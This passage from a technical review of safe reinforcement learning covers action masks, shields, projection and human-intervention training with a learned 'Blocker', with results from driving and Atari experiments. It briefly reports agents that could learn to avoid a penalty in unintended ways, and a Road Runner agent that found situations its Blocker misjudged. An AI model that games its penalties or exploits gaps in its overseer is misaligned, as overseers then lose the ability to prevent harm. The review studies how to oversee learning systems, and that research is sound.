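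As Wang explains, Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish two positions for a shield. A preemptive shield is a mask, while a post-posed one corrects an action the agent has proposed. If the agent submits a ranked list to a post-posed shield, the length of the list can affect which action is executed. If the agent in the table above could submit only its top two actions, accelerating and holding speed, the shield would reject both and pick a safe action at random. With a list of three, it would execute the agent's third choice, gentle braking.

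Könighofer and colleagues (2020) tested shields on cruise control, a task much like the worked example. They used deterministic shields and probabilistic ones, which work with estimated risks, and tried both masking and replacement. Krasowski and colleagues report that with every form of shield, agents learned from fewer samples and performed better. The study is a good argument for shielding a car that follows another, but it gives a designer little reason to choose between masking and replacement.

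### Four ways to record an overridden step

After an override, the program has to decide what to store as experience. Suppose the agent chose to accelerate at 45 metres, the program braked fully instead, and the car covered 14.25 metres, which is its reward. With a penalty of 5 for triggering the check, there are four options:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen action | accelerate | 14.25 |
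| Chosen action with a penalty | accelerate | 9.25 |
| Executed action | brake fully | 14.25 |
| Both | accelerate, and separately brake fully | 9.25 and 14.25 |

The next state is always the one the car actually reached. With a discrete mask, the chosen action and the executed action are the same, so there is no need to decide between them.

If the program records the chosen action, the agent learns a slightly different task. Krasowski and colleagues write its transition function as

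T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if a is safe in s

T′(s, a, s′) = Σ π_r(ã|s) · T(s, ã, s′), summed over the safe actions ã, if a is unsafe

where T is the original transition function and π_r is the probability with which the program selects each replacement. The reward changes in the same way. In this task, accelerating at 45 metres has exactly the consequences of whatever the program does instead.

The choice of replacement method affects whether the agent learns to stop proposing unsafe actions. For example, if accelerating is unsafe, gentle braking might have a Q-value of 240 and full braking 230. Under fallback replacement, the estimate for accelerating settles at 230, so the agent does better by choosing gentle braking itself. Under random replacement it settles at 235, still below the value of gentle braking. Under projection it settles at 240, so the agent has no reason to prefer gentle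 braking to accelerating. A penalty of 5 for proposing to accelerate would make gentle braking the better choice.

Recording the executed action violates the assumption of on-policy methods such as PPO that each action occurs in the data as often as the policy would choose it. With fallback replacement, the car brakes fully in 85 per cent of steps at this gap, while the policy gives full braking a probability of 0.05. If every step had an advantage of 1, no action would be better than another, and the updates should cancel out. But the average update to the score for full braking would be 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8, so the policy would move towards full braking only because the program used it often. If every advantage were −1, the policy would move away from full braking just as strongly.

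Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can use the executed action without this distortion. They must still take the maximum over allowed actions only, as under a mask, because the estimate for accelerating is never updated. Storing both records corrects that estimate as well. Q-learning can also learn from the chosen action alone. Krasowski and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues (2020), who found that Q-learning then needs no change, whereas policy-gradient methods must include the projection in the gradient to learn stably.

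### A benchmark on a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared the reward agents obtained with masking, replacement and projection on their simulated pendulum and quadrotor tasks, and saw no safety violations by protected agents on either. The agent has to balance the pendulum, which has two state variables, upright. It also has to stabilise the quadrotor, which moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables. They trained agents with five algorithm variants: PPO with discrete and with continuous actions, deep Q-networks, SAC, and TD3, another off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds and used the same precomputed set of safe states for all methods.

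Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average over the five variants. The table gives three of these variants' average rewards on the quadrotor after training, with the chosen action recorded. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Random safe action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
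| Fallback action | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Mask | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

The best protected method differs in each column. Masking came last with continuous PPO and first with TD3, although it used the same rescaling both times. Many of the differences are no larger than the standard deviations, which lie between 0.06 and 0.11 for the protected continuous PPO agents. The average therefore gives a designer only weak guidance about any particular algorithm. On the pendulum, nearly all combinations ended with almost the same reward.

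Protection usually improved the reward as well as safety. After training, the unprotected agents that used continuous PPO, TD3 or SAC had violation rates of 0.94 or higher and very low rewards. The exception was unprotected discrete PPO, which committed violations during training but none in the final tests, and scored slightly better than any protected agent in its column.

The results for the four records largely agree with the theory. With discrete PPO and random replacement, recording the chosen action gave −0.13 and the program overrode 2 per cent of steps, compared with −0.42 and 82 per cent for recording the executed action. With TD3, which is off-policy, recording the executed action did slightly better than recording the chosen one (−0.18 against −0.19).

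On average, penalising the agent for triggering the check gave the best results for both replacement and projection. For discrete PPO with projection, the penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut the share of corrected steps from 46 to 2 per cent. Projection alone may give the agent no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, which would explain this improvement. For SAC with projection, the penalty reduced the share of corrected steps only slightly, from 52 to 49 per cent. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that on other tasks an agent might learn to avoid the penalty in ways the designer did not intend.

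They think the results will probably carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complex machine with a simple model and treat the remaining differences as disturbances. This is a good argument about the safety check but a weaker one about the ranking of the methods. The ranking depends on how a network learns, and a policy that drives through traffic has far more to learn than one that keeps a drone in place.

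The benchmark also puts continuous masking at a disadvantage because it used linear rescaling, which requires a shared centre. Krasowski and colleagues describe this mask's quadrotor results as mixed. The benchmark did not include the later ray and generator masks, so it cannot show how well continuous masking compares with replacement today.

### Comparisons in driving

Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) compared masking with projection in adaptive cruise control, a task close to the worked example, and found that masking converged slightly faster. This is a minor advantage when both methods keep the car safe. Krasowski and colleagues found no other study that compared masking with another provably safe method in a specific application.

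Wang's results favoured projection. The agents trained with PPO on 40-second scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways, and had to reach a goal area among the recorded vehicles. Wang compared them with an earlier masking agent. The table gives results on the test scenarios with the protection in place and after its removal.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Reached the goal, protection removed | Collided, protection removed |
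| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never protected | 83.4% | 3.1% | – | – |
| Projection | 93.2% | 0% | 47.7% | 29.3% |
| Projection with a penalty | 88.1% | 0% | 90.0% | 4.3% |
| Mask | 85.7% | 0% | 60.7% | 23% |

The masking agent reached the goal less often than either projection agent. However, it chose high-level manoeuvres, which a separate planner turned into a path, while the projection agents controlled acceleration and turning directly. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the masking agent's lower score may come from having only three actions. The comparison is therefore better evidence about coarse actions than about masking. The masking agent still reached the goal slightly more often than the unprotected agent, and it never collided.

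The penalty in this experiment grew with the size of the correction. It made the agent somewhat less successful while the protection was in place, but far safer once the protection was removed. The agent with plain projection had relied on the corrections, and without them it also drove off the road in almost 19 per cent of scenarios. Both results are consistent with projection giving the agent no reason to prefer safe actions to unsafe ones. The masking agent also did much worse without its mask, as the Craftax agents did.

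Recorded vehicles do not react to the agent, so Wang also tested the projection agents in a traffic simulator where the other vehicles do. Neither agent collided, but the one without the penalty reached the goal in 68.8 per cent of scenarios, compared with 82.4 per cent for the one with the penalty and 88.0 per cent for the unprotected agent. Projection's advantage on the recordings may therefore not hold when other vehicles react. Wang did not report simulator results for the masking agent.

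Wang and Althoff's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* describes a more thorough version of projection. Their program predicts every position that other vehicles could legally reach, then finds the safe path for the next two seconds that is closest to the one the agent proposed. The path must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. If there is no such path, the car continues on the last safe one, and when that runs out it switches to an emergency manoeuvre such as full braking. During training the agent never caused a collision and learned much faster than an unprotected one.

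Each safety calculation took 473 milliseconds on average, but the car was supposed to replan every 400 milliseconds. The program was a prototype, and Wang and Althoff expect faster code to reduce the time. Finding the closest safe path took only about 112 milliseconds. Most of the rest was spent predicting traffic and computing where the car could safely go, and a mask for the same task would need much of that work too.

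### What the choice depends on

The choice depends mostly on whether the actions are discrete or continuous. In Wang and Althoff's overview of safe driving agents, all the studies that use masks have discrete actions, while those with continuous actions replace or project unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues found that masks were particularly easy to implement for discrete actions and performed well with them. The computation needed for checking grows in proportion to the number of actions, but for the car it is only three or four evaluations of the safe-distance formula per step.

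Fallback replacement needs only one check per step, so it may be the only feasible method when each check requires a long simulation or when there are very many actions. It also suits a human overseer, who can stop a dangerous action far more easily than list all the safe ones in advance. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues found that a fallback with a penalty was simple to build and among the best performers. The newer continuous masks are an alternative if the safe actions form a convex set that the program can compute quickly.

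Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable control barrier function or predictive controller. In their experiments, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so projection needed a fallback as well. However, projection changes the agent's proposed action as little as possible, which is useful in a car with passengers, provided that a penalty teaches the agent not to depend on the correction.

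If a method overrides the agent, the action the program should record depends on the learning algorithm. With PPO, it should record the action the agent chose, preferably with a penalty, while an off-policy algorithm can also use the action actually executed. A designer who trains the four-action car with PPO can avoid this decision by using a mask, which takes almost no compute here and preserves the agent's preferences among the safe actions.

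## Experiments with action masks in driving

Researchers mask the actions of driving agents for two purposes. A safety mask forbids actions that could lead to a collision. An efficiency mask forbids actions that are impossible, illegal or pointless, such as changing to the left from the leftmost lane, so that the agent does not spend training time on them. Both masks enter the learning algorithm in the same way, and many studies combine them, but an error in a safety mask is more serious because it may cause a crash rather than just waste a step. Faster learning under a mask is therefore not evidence of safety unless the mask checks for collisions.

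### Changing lanes on motorways

The early work was on lane changes. Mukadam and colleagues (2017) trained a deep Q-network to change lanes on a motorway and masked some of its Q-values, a technique called Q-masking. Mirchevska and colleagues (2018) used the safe braking distance to decide which actions to mask, much as in the worked example.

In *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) applied a mask only after training. Their agent, also a deep Q-network, decided when to switch lanes on simulated routes with two-way traffic and traffic lights, while a separate program planned the car's path and speed. For the tests, the researchers added one of two sets of rules. The first forbade switching lanes while the car was moving slowly in the lane its route required. The second also forbade entering the oncoming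 lane or the cycle lane.

| Driver | Reached the destination |
| --- | --- |
| Random choices | 8% |
| Hand-written rules only | 79% |
| Trained agent, no mask | 83% |
| Trained agent, first set of rules | 84.5% |
| Trained agent, second set of rules | 90% |

Each trained agent's figure is the median of ten training runs, with 100 test trips per run. The first set of rules changed the outcome of only one or two trips in a hundred, which could be chance. The second set helped more but slightly lowered the speed. One trip in ten still failed, because the rules covered only a few obvious mistakes. The agent had already made its mistakes in training before the mask was added, so the study also does not test safe exploration.

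In 2020, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, used a safety mask during training as well. They built on Mirchevska's work and pointed out a gap in earlier masks of this kind, which gave no guarantee once every action had failed the check. Their agent could change to the left, change to the right or stay in its lane. Before each choice, a program did the following:

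1. It removed lane changes that would take the car off the road.
2. It computed every area that each nearby vehicle could reach, given physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing on a motorway.
3. It planned a path for each remaining action and added hard braking at the end.
4. It permitted the action only if the path stayed clear of all those areas and ended in a state from which the car could remain safe.

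If no action passed, a verified cruise control took over and kept the car in its lane. The first step was an efficiency mask, and the others formed a safety mask.

The researchers used 5.1 hours of drone recordings from German motorways, cut into scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. In each scenario they replaced one vehicle with the agent and made that vehicle's final position the goal. They trained PPO agents with two kinds of network, one of which had a memory for earlier observations. The table shows results on scenarios not used in training.

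| Agent | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mask, network with memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| No mask, network without memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| Mask, network with memory | 0% | 87.5% |
| Mask, network without memory | 0% | 75.4% |

The masked agents caused no collisions in training either, but they reached fewer goals. Krasowski and colleagues explain that in dense traffic the predicted areas leave the car little room. Another likely reason is that the goals came from human drivers, who sometimes drove closer to the vehicle ahead than the safe distance, which the masked agents never did. The masked agents' average speeds almost matched those of the human drivers.

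The safe distance in this study is short because it assumes a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and that both vehicles can brake at 11.5 m/s². For a car at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 21.6 metres, compared with 50.9 metres for a car holding its speed in the worked example. Braking at 11.5 m/s² requires good tyres and a dry road, so the same mask would be unsafe in the rain.

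The researchers then tested the masked agents without their mask and the unmasked agents with one. The agents trained with a mask collided in 23 per cent of scenarios if they had memory and 27 per cent if they did not, because they had never experienced the dangerous situations they now had to handle. The agents trained without a mask caused no collisions and reached 87 per cent of goals, as many as the better masked agent had reached with its mask.

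Masked agents needed one million training steps instead of three million, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, so training used about 16 times as much computation. This is an argument for leaving the mask out until training is over when a car learns in a simulator. A car that learns on a real road can't leave it out, because it would have to cause the kind of collisions that the unmasked agents learned from.

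### Merging

When two roads join, the vehicle ahead is not the only danger. Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, trained agents to merge in a simulator in which up to eight learning agents drove at once. Each agent adjusted its acceleration in small steps and could also brake hard. The researchers modelled their mask on that of Mukadam and colleagues and combined three parts:

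- a kinematic mask, which kept acceleration and its rate of change within comfortable limits
- a traffic-rule mask, which enforced the speed limit
- a safety mask, which kept a distance from the vehicle in front

The safety mask took its limit from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic researchers use to imitate how people follow one another. The highest permitted acceleration is

a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²), with s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

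Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed limit, s the gap, Δv the speed at which the car is closing the gap, s₀ a minimum gap of 2 metres, T a time gap, a and b the acceleration and braking limits, and δ a constant. If the gap is shorter than s\*, the result is negative and the car has to slow down. Unlike the safe-distance formula, this one has no proof that the car can always stop in time.

Hu and colleagues compared five methods in 100 random scenarios. All five used the mask, so the results cannot show how much it contributed, although they do show what it failed to prevent.

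| Method, all with the mask | Finished without a collision | Finished without any penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method, trained in two stages | 100% | 95% |
| First training stage only | 93% | 64% |
| Trained in a single stage | 77% | 23% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 80% | 12% |
| Intelligent Driver Model with merging rules | 94% | 57% |

The agent that learned everything in a single stage crashed in 23 scenarios even though the mask was active throughout. The mask was based only on the vehicle ahead in the same lane, but the danger in merging comes from traffic on the other road. The fully trained agent avoided collisions because it had learned to negotiate with other drivers, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this learned behaviour does not fully guarantee safety.

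### Overrides for a car that gets too close

One experiment closely resembles the worked example but does not use a mask. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, trained an agent to follow a vehicle in a single lane at a time gap, or headway, of two seconds. The agent controlled the accelerator and brake pedals directly. Two rules, which the researchers call safety cages, set a minimum for the brake:

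- The headway rule applies below 1.6 seconds and demands full braking at 0.5 seconds.
- The time-to-collision rule applies below 2.5 seconds and demands full braking at 1 second.

The car applies the highest of three braking values, which come from the headway rule, the time-to-collision rule and the agent. This happens after the agent has chosen its action, so it is overriding rather than masking.

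When a car travels at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind a vehicle moving at 25 m/s, the headway is 1.5 seconds and the rule requires a quarter of full braking. The rules start to intervene at 48 metres, close to the 50.9 metres below which the safe-distance mask does not allow the car to hold its speed. Behind a stationary vehicle, the rules intervene much too late, because they first require only light braking at 75 metres, and stopping at 6 m/s² takes that entire distance. The experiment could not reveal this weakness because the vehicle ahead never drove slower than 17 m/s in training.

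The researchers trained the agents with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, for 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes. The agent without safety cages collided 30 times, and the agent with them never did. The agent with safety cages, which received a small penalty for each intervention, was the first to reach the highest level of reward.

Kuutti and colleagues then switched the safety cages off and tested each agent for up to ten hours in a more detailed simulator. Neither agent collided, and the shortest headway was 1.69 seconds for the agent trained with safety cages and 1.53 seconds for the other. When the agents used a deliberately small network, the one trained without safety cages crashed in all 120 test drives, while the one trained with them never crashed.

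These agents kept their distance without protection, whereas the masked lane-changing agents crashed in about a quarter of scenarios. The tasks differ too much to compare overriding and masking fairly. Kuutti and colleagues rewarded their agent at every step for staying near a two-second headway, which encouraged it to keep its distance whether or not the safety cages were active.

### Crossing intersections

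At an intersection, the mask has to account for vehicles that approach from the side. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2018) trained a deep Q-network to turn at an intersection without signs or lights. The agent could wait or set off with an acceleration of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 m/s².

The mask predicted where every vehicle would be until the agent's car had completed its turn, on the assumption that the other vehicles would keep their speed. It surrounded each predicted position with a margin for error, which started at 2 metres and grew with time along a curve that the researchers fitted to real prediction errors and set at about six standard deviations. The agent had three possible accelerations, and the mask forbade any that would make the car's predicted position overlap with one of these zones. If it forbade all three, the car waited.

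This mask requires much less computation than one that covers every possible movement, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Isele and colleagues base it on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity strays far from its average. They halve the limit because a vehicle that is farther away than predicted poses no danger:

Pr(vehicle leaves its margin) ≤ 1/(2k²)

where k is the margin in standard deviations. For k = 6, this is 1.4 per cent per vehicle. The halving is valid only if errors in both directions are equally likely. Without that assumption the limit is 1/(1 + k²), or 2.7 per cent. The true probability is probably far lower than either figure, since Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution. The guarantee also assumes that other drivers want to avoid a crash, so it does not cover someone who speeds up to block the turn.

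In 20,000 simulated turns, the agent had no collisions during training. It learned to choose among the actions the mask allowed. One version earned reward for keeping far from other vehicles. Early in training it often passed within 10 metres of them, but after about 7,000 turns it rarely did, and distances of around 20 metres had become common. In sparse traffic it often waited a little longer than the mask required, while in dense traffic it tended to take the first opening. Another version learned to make other vehicles brake less. A rule-based driver with the same predictions and a larger fixed margin did much worse than the trained agents, so learning helped even though the mask already prevented collisions.

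Isele and colleagues also tried the distance-keeping version on a real car with lidar and radar as it turned left at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. They report no figures for this test.

A stricter mask appears in the work of Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. Their agent picked one of 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration, or a fallback manoeuvre, and could decide again every 0.4 seconds. The safety mask had two parts:

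- The lane mask used an invariably safe braking set, which contains the positions and speeds at which the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and obeys the speed limit. The car had to stay in this set throughout the planned manoeuvre and the fallback after it.
- The intersection mask identified each zone where the car's path crossed that of another vehicle, and the earliest time the other vehicle could get there. It forbade any manoeuvre that would have the car in the zone from that time on.

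The program checked two fallbacks for each action. One was to brake to a standstill. The other was to accelerate out of the intersection and then brake, to avoid stopping in the path of crossing traffic.

The researchers trained PPO agents on recordings from three intersections in Aachen. All agents, including the baseline, had an efficiency mask that blocked nonexistent lanes, forbidden directions and changes of decision during a lane change, so the comparison isolates the effect of the safety mask. Each cell gives the share of test scenarios in which the agent reached its goal and, in brackets, the share in which it caused a collision.

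| Agent | First crossroads | Second crossroads | T-junction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency mask only | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| With lane mask | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| With intersection mask | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| With both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Only the complete mask prevented all collisions. Compared with the baseline, it reduced the agent's successes by 55 per cent at the first crossroads, 43 per cent at the second and 62 per cent at the T-junction. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this mainly to cautious assumptions. The mask did not use rules such as right of way, so the car had to allow for vehicles that should have stopped for it. At a more complex junction the masked agent mostly stood still, and the researchers left that junction out.

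They also conclude that the lane mask improves driving while reducing collisions. It did both at the two crossroads, where the agent reached its goal about ten percentage points more often. At the T-junction, the agent reached its goal slightly less often and collided slightly more. The lane mask probably helps the agent learn by removing bad options, but three intersections are too few to show how reliably it helps.

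### The largest safe step in parking

In parking, the car moves slowly among obstacles that stand still, which makes the safety check much easier. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HOPE*, describe a planner that chooses a steering angle and a speed for each short step. For every steering angle δ, the mask gives the highest speed that does not lead to a collision:

v\*(δ) = the largest v for which the car does not collide during the step

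Computing this each time would take too long, so the program calculates in advance how far the car's body would reach in every direction for each combination of steering angle and speed. During driving, it only compares these distances with the measured distances to the obstacles. Suppose the front bumper is 2.5 metres from the car's reference point, an obstacle is 3.1 metres straight ahead of that point, and the program considers steps in multiples of 0.25 metres. If the car goes straight, a step of 0.5 metres brings the bumper to 3.0 metres and a step of 0.75 metres brings it to 3.25, so the mask permits at most 0.5 metres. With the wheels turned, the car might clear the obstacle and be allowed a longer step. The calculation takes 2.8 milliseconds.

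The mask makes steering angles that leave little room less probable and those that leave none impossible. The program also caps the speed at the permitted maximum after the agent has chosen it, so the method combines masking with a form of projection.

Checking only the next step fails on a motorway but is enough in the garage, because the car can stop after each step and nothing will run into it. It would not be enough if a pedestrian or another car were moving there. The check could also miss a thin post that lies between two of the directions in which the program measures distance.

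Jiang and colleagues trained the planner for 100,000 episodes with PPO and with SAC. Near the parking space, a geometric method could take over if it found a clear path of arcs and straight lines. The table gives the success rate over 2,000 tests for each type of task. Agents not restricted by the mask still received it as input but could ignore it. Hybrid A\*, a widely used search method, is the baseline without learning.

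| Parking task | PPO, mask | PPO, no mask | SAC, mask | SAC, no mask | Hybrid A\* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, at right angles to the road | 100% | 96.9% | 100% | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Complex, parallel | 97.5% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 36.5% | 60.2% |
| Extreme, parallel | 94.2% | 62.4% | 97.5% | 23.4% | 16.8% |

The mask helped greatly in parking spaces as little as 60 centimetres longer than the car, but made little difference in easy ones. At the intersections, by contrast, the agent reached roughly half as many goals with the mask as without it. A parking mask can be almost exact because the obstacles don't move, while an intersection mask has to block any action that would take the car somewhere another vehicle might reach.

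Jiang and colleagues then adjusted the planner to the dimensions of a real car, a Changan CS55E-Rock, and tested it in an indoor garage. The planner parked the car at right angles to the road, parallel to it and in a dead end, none of which it had trained on. This is good evidence that the planner works outside the simulator, but three layouts are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Masks for traffic rules and steering

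Some masks enforce rules of good driving without checking for collisions. Rudolf and colleagues built one with fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the vehicle behind is approaching fast" can be partly true. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reports that the mask forbade overtaking on the right and cutting in front of faster traffic, and that agents learned more quickly to merge on simulated motorways. The mask applied only to lane changes, not to speed, so it did not stop the agent from driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Guo and colleagues also used masks at intersections without traffic lights to enforce speed limits and forbid illegal turns.

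Delavari and colleagues tested a pure efficiency mask in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. Their PPO agent steered in steps of 0.1 on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and either applied 20 per cent throttle or coasted. It had no brake. They compared nine sets of actions, including these:

- The full set offered every steering value between −0.5 and 0.5.
- Dynamic masking permitted only values within 0.2 of the current one. With the wheel at 0.1, the agent could choose from −0.1 to 0.3.
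- Relative reduction replaced steering values with changes of −0.2 to 0.2 from the current position. The mask forbade only changes that would exceed the limit.

With dynamic masking, each network output always stands for the same steering value, and the mask hides the outputs whose values are out of reach. If the program instead renumbered the available values at every step, the first output might mean −0.2 at one step and 0.3 at the next, and the agent could not learn what that output does.

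With relative reduction, the agent began to converge after about a million steps, roughly twice as fast as with the full set. On routes with one turn, it reached the goal in 70 per cent of tests, compared with 25 per cent with dynamic masking, but it did best with the full set. On routes with several turns, it succeeded half the time with the full set, dynamic masking, relative reduction or a fixed list of five steering values. It also learned quickly with the fixed list. With relative steering over the whole range from −1 to 1, it failed on every route with several turns.

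The evidence therefore suggests that smaller action sets speed up learning, but it gives little reason to prefer a mask that changes with the state over a well-chosen fixed list. The evidence is also limited. Delavari and colleagues ran each route five times, so the 70 per cent success rate on the four one-turn routes means 14 successes in 20 runs.

This mask does not account for other vehicles. It would let the car in the worked example accelerate into the vehicle ahead, as long as the steering moved smoothly. It could also make a crash more likely, because a car that needs to swerve would take three steps to move its steering from 0 to 0.5. A designer who wants both benefits should let the safety check override the efficiency mask, so that the mask never removes the only safe action.

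### From simulators to public roads

All the agents described above learned in a simulator or on recorded traffic. Such experiments are good for comparing agents because masked and unmasked cars can face the same situations. They provide good evidence that a mask prevents collisions when its assumptions hold, and that the more cautious masks keep the car from reaching many of its goals. However, the collision rates they report are a poor guide to collision rates on real roads.

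Recorded vehicles do not react to the agent's car. If it slows down, the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded track and may drive straight through it. Both studies by Krasowski and colleagues leave out collisions that the agent did not cause, which is reasonable when the other driver is a recording. On a real road, the driver behind might brake in time or might swerve and hit someone else. The same limitation can make a mask look too cautious, since real drivers, unlike recorded ones, often slow down to let a car in.

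Simulated vehicles can react, but only in the ways they were programmed to. Isele and colleagues had no collisions in 20,000 simulated turns. If those turns were independent and equally risky, the true rate could still be as high as one collision in about 6,700 turns, at 95 per cent confidence. A car that made ten such turns a day would make 6,700 of them in less than two years. This estimate also holds only for traffic that behaves like the simulation. Recordings have the same problem with rare events, since 5.1 hours of motorway traffic contain few emergencies, if any.

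The car's task was also easier in the experiments than it would be in a city. In the Aachen study, the agent received the exact position and speed of every vehicle, nothing blocked its view, and the researchers had removed all pedestrians and cyclists. They also left out scenarios that began in a state that could not be shown to be safe. That is a fair way to test the guarantee, which applies only to safe starting states, but on a road another driver can put the car in an unsafe state at any moment.

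The two tests on real cars do not fill this gap, because the cars in Mountain View and in the parking garage executed policies that had finished learning in simulation. The tests are evidence that a masked policy can handle real sensors and steering, but not that a mask can protect a car that is still exploring, which is when a mask during training matters most. Computation time is another obstacle for the most thorough checks. The set-based motorway mask took more than five seconds per training step, and a car on the road would need the result in a fraction of a second.

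Researchers can test some of a mask's assumptions without putting a car that is still learning on the road. Krasowski and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted areas with the recorded movements of real traffic, which engineers call a reachset conformance test. In the worked example, this would mean searching recordings for any vehicle that braked harder than 8 m/s². One such vehicle would show that the mask needs a larger gap, but finding none in a few hours of recordings would prove very little.

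## Teachers who interrupt the agent

A program can compute a mask only if it has a rule that separates safe actions from dangerous ones. The safe-distance formula does this for following a vehicle, but nobody has a rule for every danger on the road. Companies that test self-driving cars have therefore long relied on human drivers, who take over when they expect the car to make a mistake. Saunders and colleagues turned this practice into a training method called human-intervention reinforcement learning.

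### From the overseer to the Blocker

The human overseer controls the connection between the agent and its environment. Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the overseer sees it together with the current state.
2. If the action is acceptable, the overseer lets it through.
3. If it is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward.
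4. The program stores the state, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it.

Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The overseer's decisions determine which actions count as catastrophic, so nobody has to define them in advance.

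The stored decisions become training data for the Blocker, a neural network that learns to predict whether the overseer would block an action. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, it permanently replaces the overseer. The method works with any learning algorithm because it changes only what passes between the agent and the environment.

The Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each action, and the program blocks every action whose number exceeds a threshold. Suppose it outputs 0.3 for accelerating at a gap of 50 metres, which is dangerous, and 0.15 for accelerating at 65 metres, which is safe. A threshold of 0.5 would block neither action, 0.1 would block both, and 0.2 would block only the dangerous one. Missing a catastrophe is far worse than blocking a harmless action, so Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising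 it until the agent can learn the task.

A Blocker that rarely misses a catastrophic action can still let many through over time. In Pong, a newly started agent attempted a catastrophic action about once in 166 observations. If a car made two decisions a second and attempted catastrophic actions at the same rate, a Blocker that missed one per cent of them would let one through every 2.3 hours.

The program also needs a safe action to execute in place of a blocked one. In two of the three Atari games, the researchers fixed this substitute in advance. In the third, they used "action pruning", which penalizes the agent for the blocked action and makes it choose again. The program never blocks the action that the Blocker rates least dangerous, so at least one action is always available.

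Letting the agent choose again after each blocked action gives the same action probabilities as a mask. For example, the earlier policy brakes gently with probability 0.15 and fully with probability 0.05. If the Blocker allows only braking and the agent draws from this policy until it picks a permitted action, it brakes gently three times as often as fully. However, it needs five draws on average and receives four penalties, while a mask requires one draw and gives no penalty. The environment also has to wait until the agent picks a permitted action, which is possible in a game but not in traffic.

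### Results in three Atari games

Two of the researchers took turns overseeing a new agent for 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down. The Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Catastrophes with oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | The same action without firing | None |
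| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | The agent chose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and in Road Runner they died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. Oversight made those deaths 50 times rarer, or about one in 10,000 frames. A car that took two steps per second and crashed once in 10,000 steps would still crash about every 83 minutes.

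In Road Runner, the agent eventually found situations that an early version of the Blocker misjudged. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. An overseer who makes a decision every second for hours will make mistakes, so the labels are well worth checking before the Blocker takes over.

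The Pong Blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs and another learning algorithm, and even by one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is encouraging, but the forbidden zone in Pong is an unusually simple danger. A Blocker for road traffic would have to recognise many kinds of danger, so the Road Runner results are a better guide to how well it would work.

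Interrupting the agents did not seem to slow their learning. They improved faster than agents that received only penalties, and they scored much better.

### Why penalties alone did not last

The agents that faced only penalties once human oversight ended kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. This may have happened because they sampled actions from their policies and so occasionally picked a very improbable one, or because further training erased what the network had learned about the danger.

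To find out which, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered Pong. They varied whether the agent chose its actions at random or always took the most probable one, and whether it kept learning.

| How the agent chose | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
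| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

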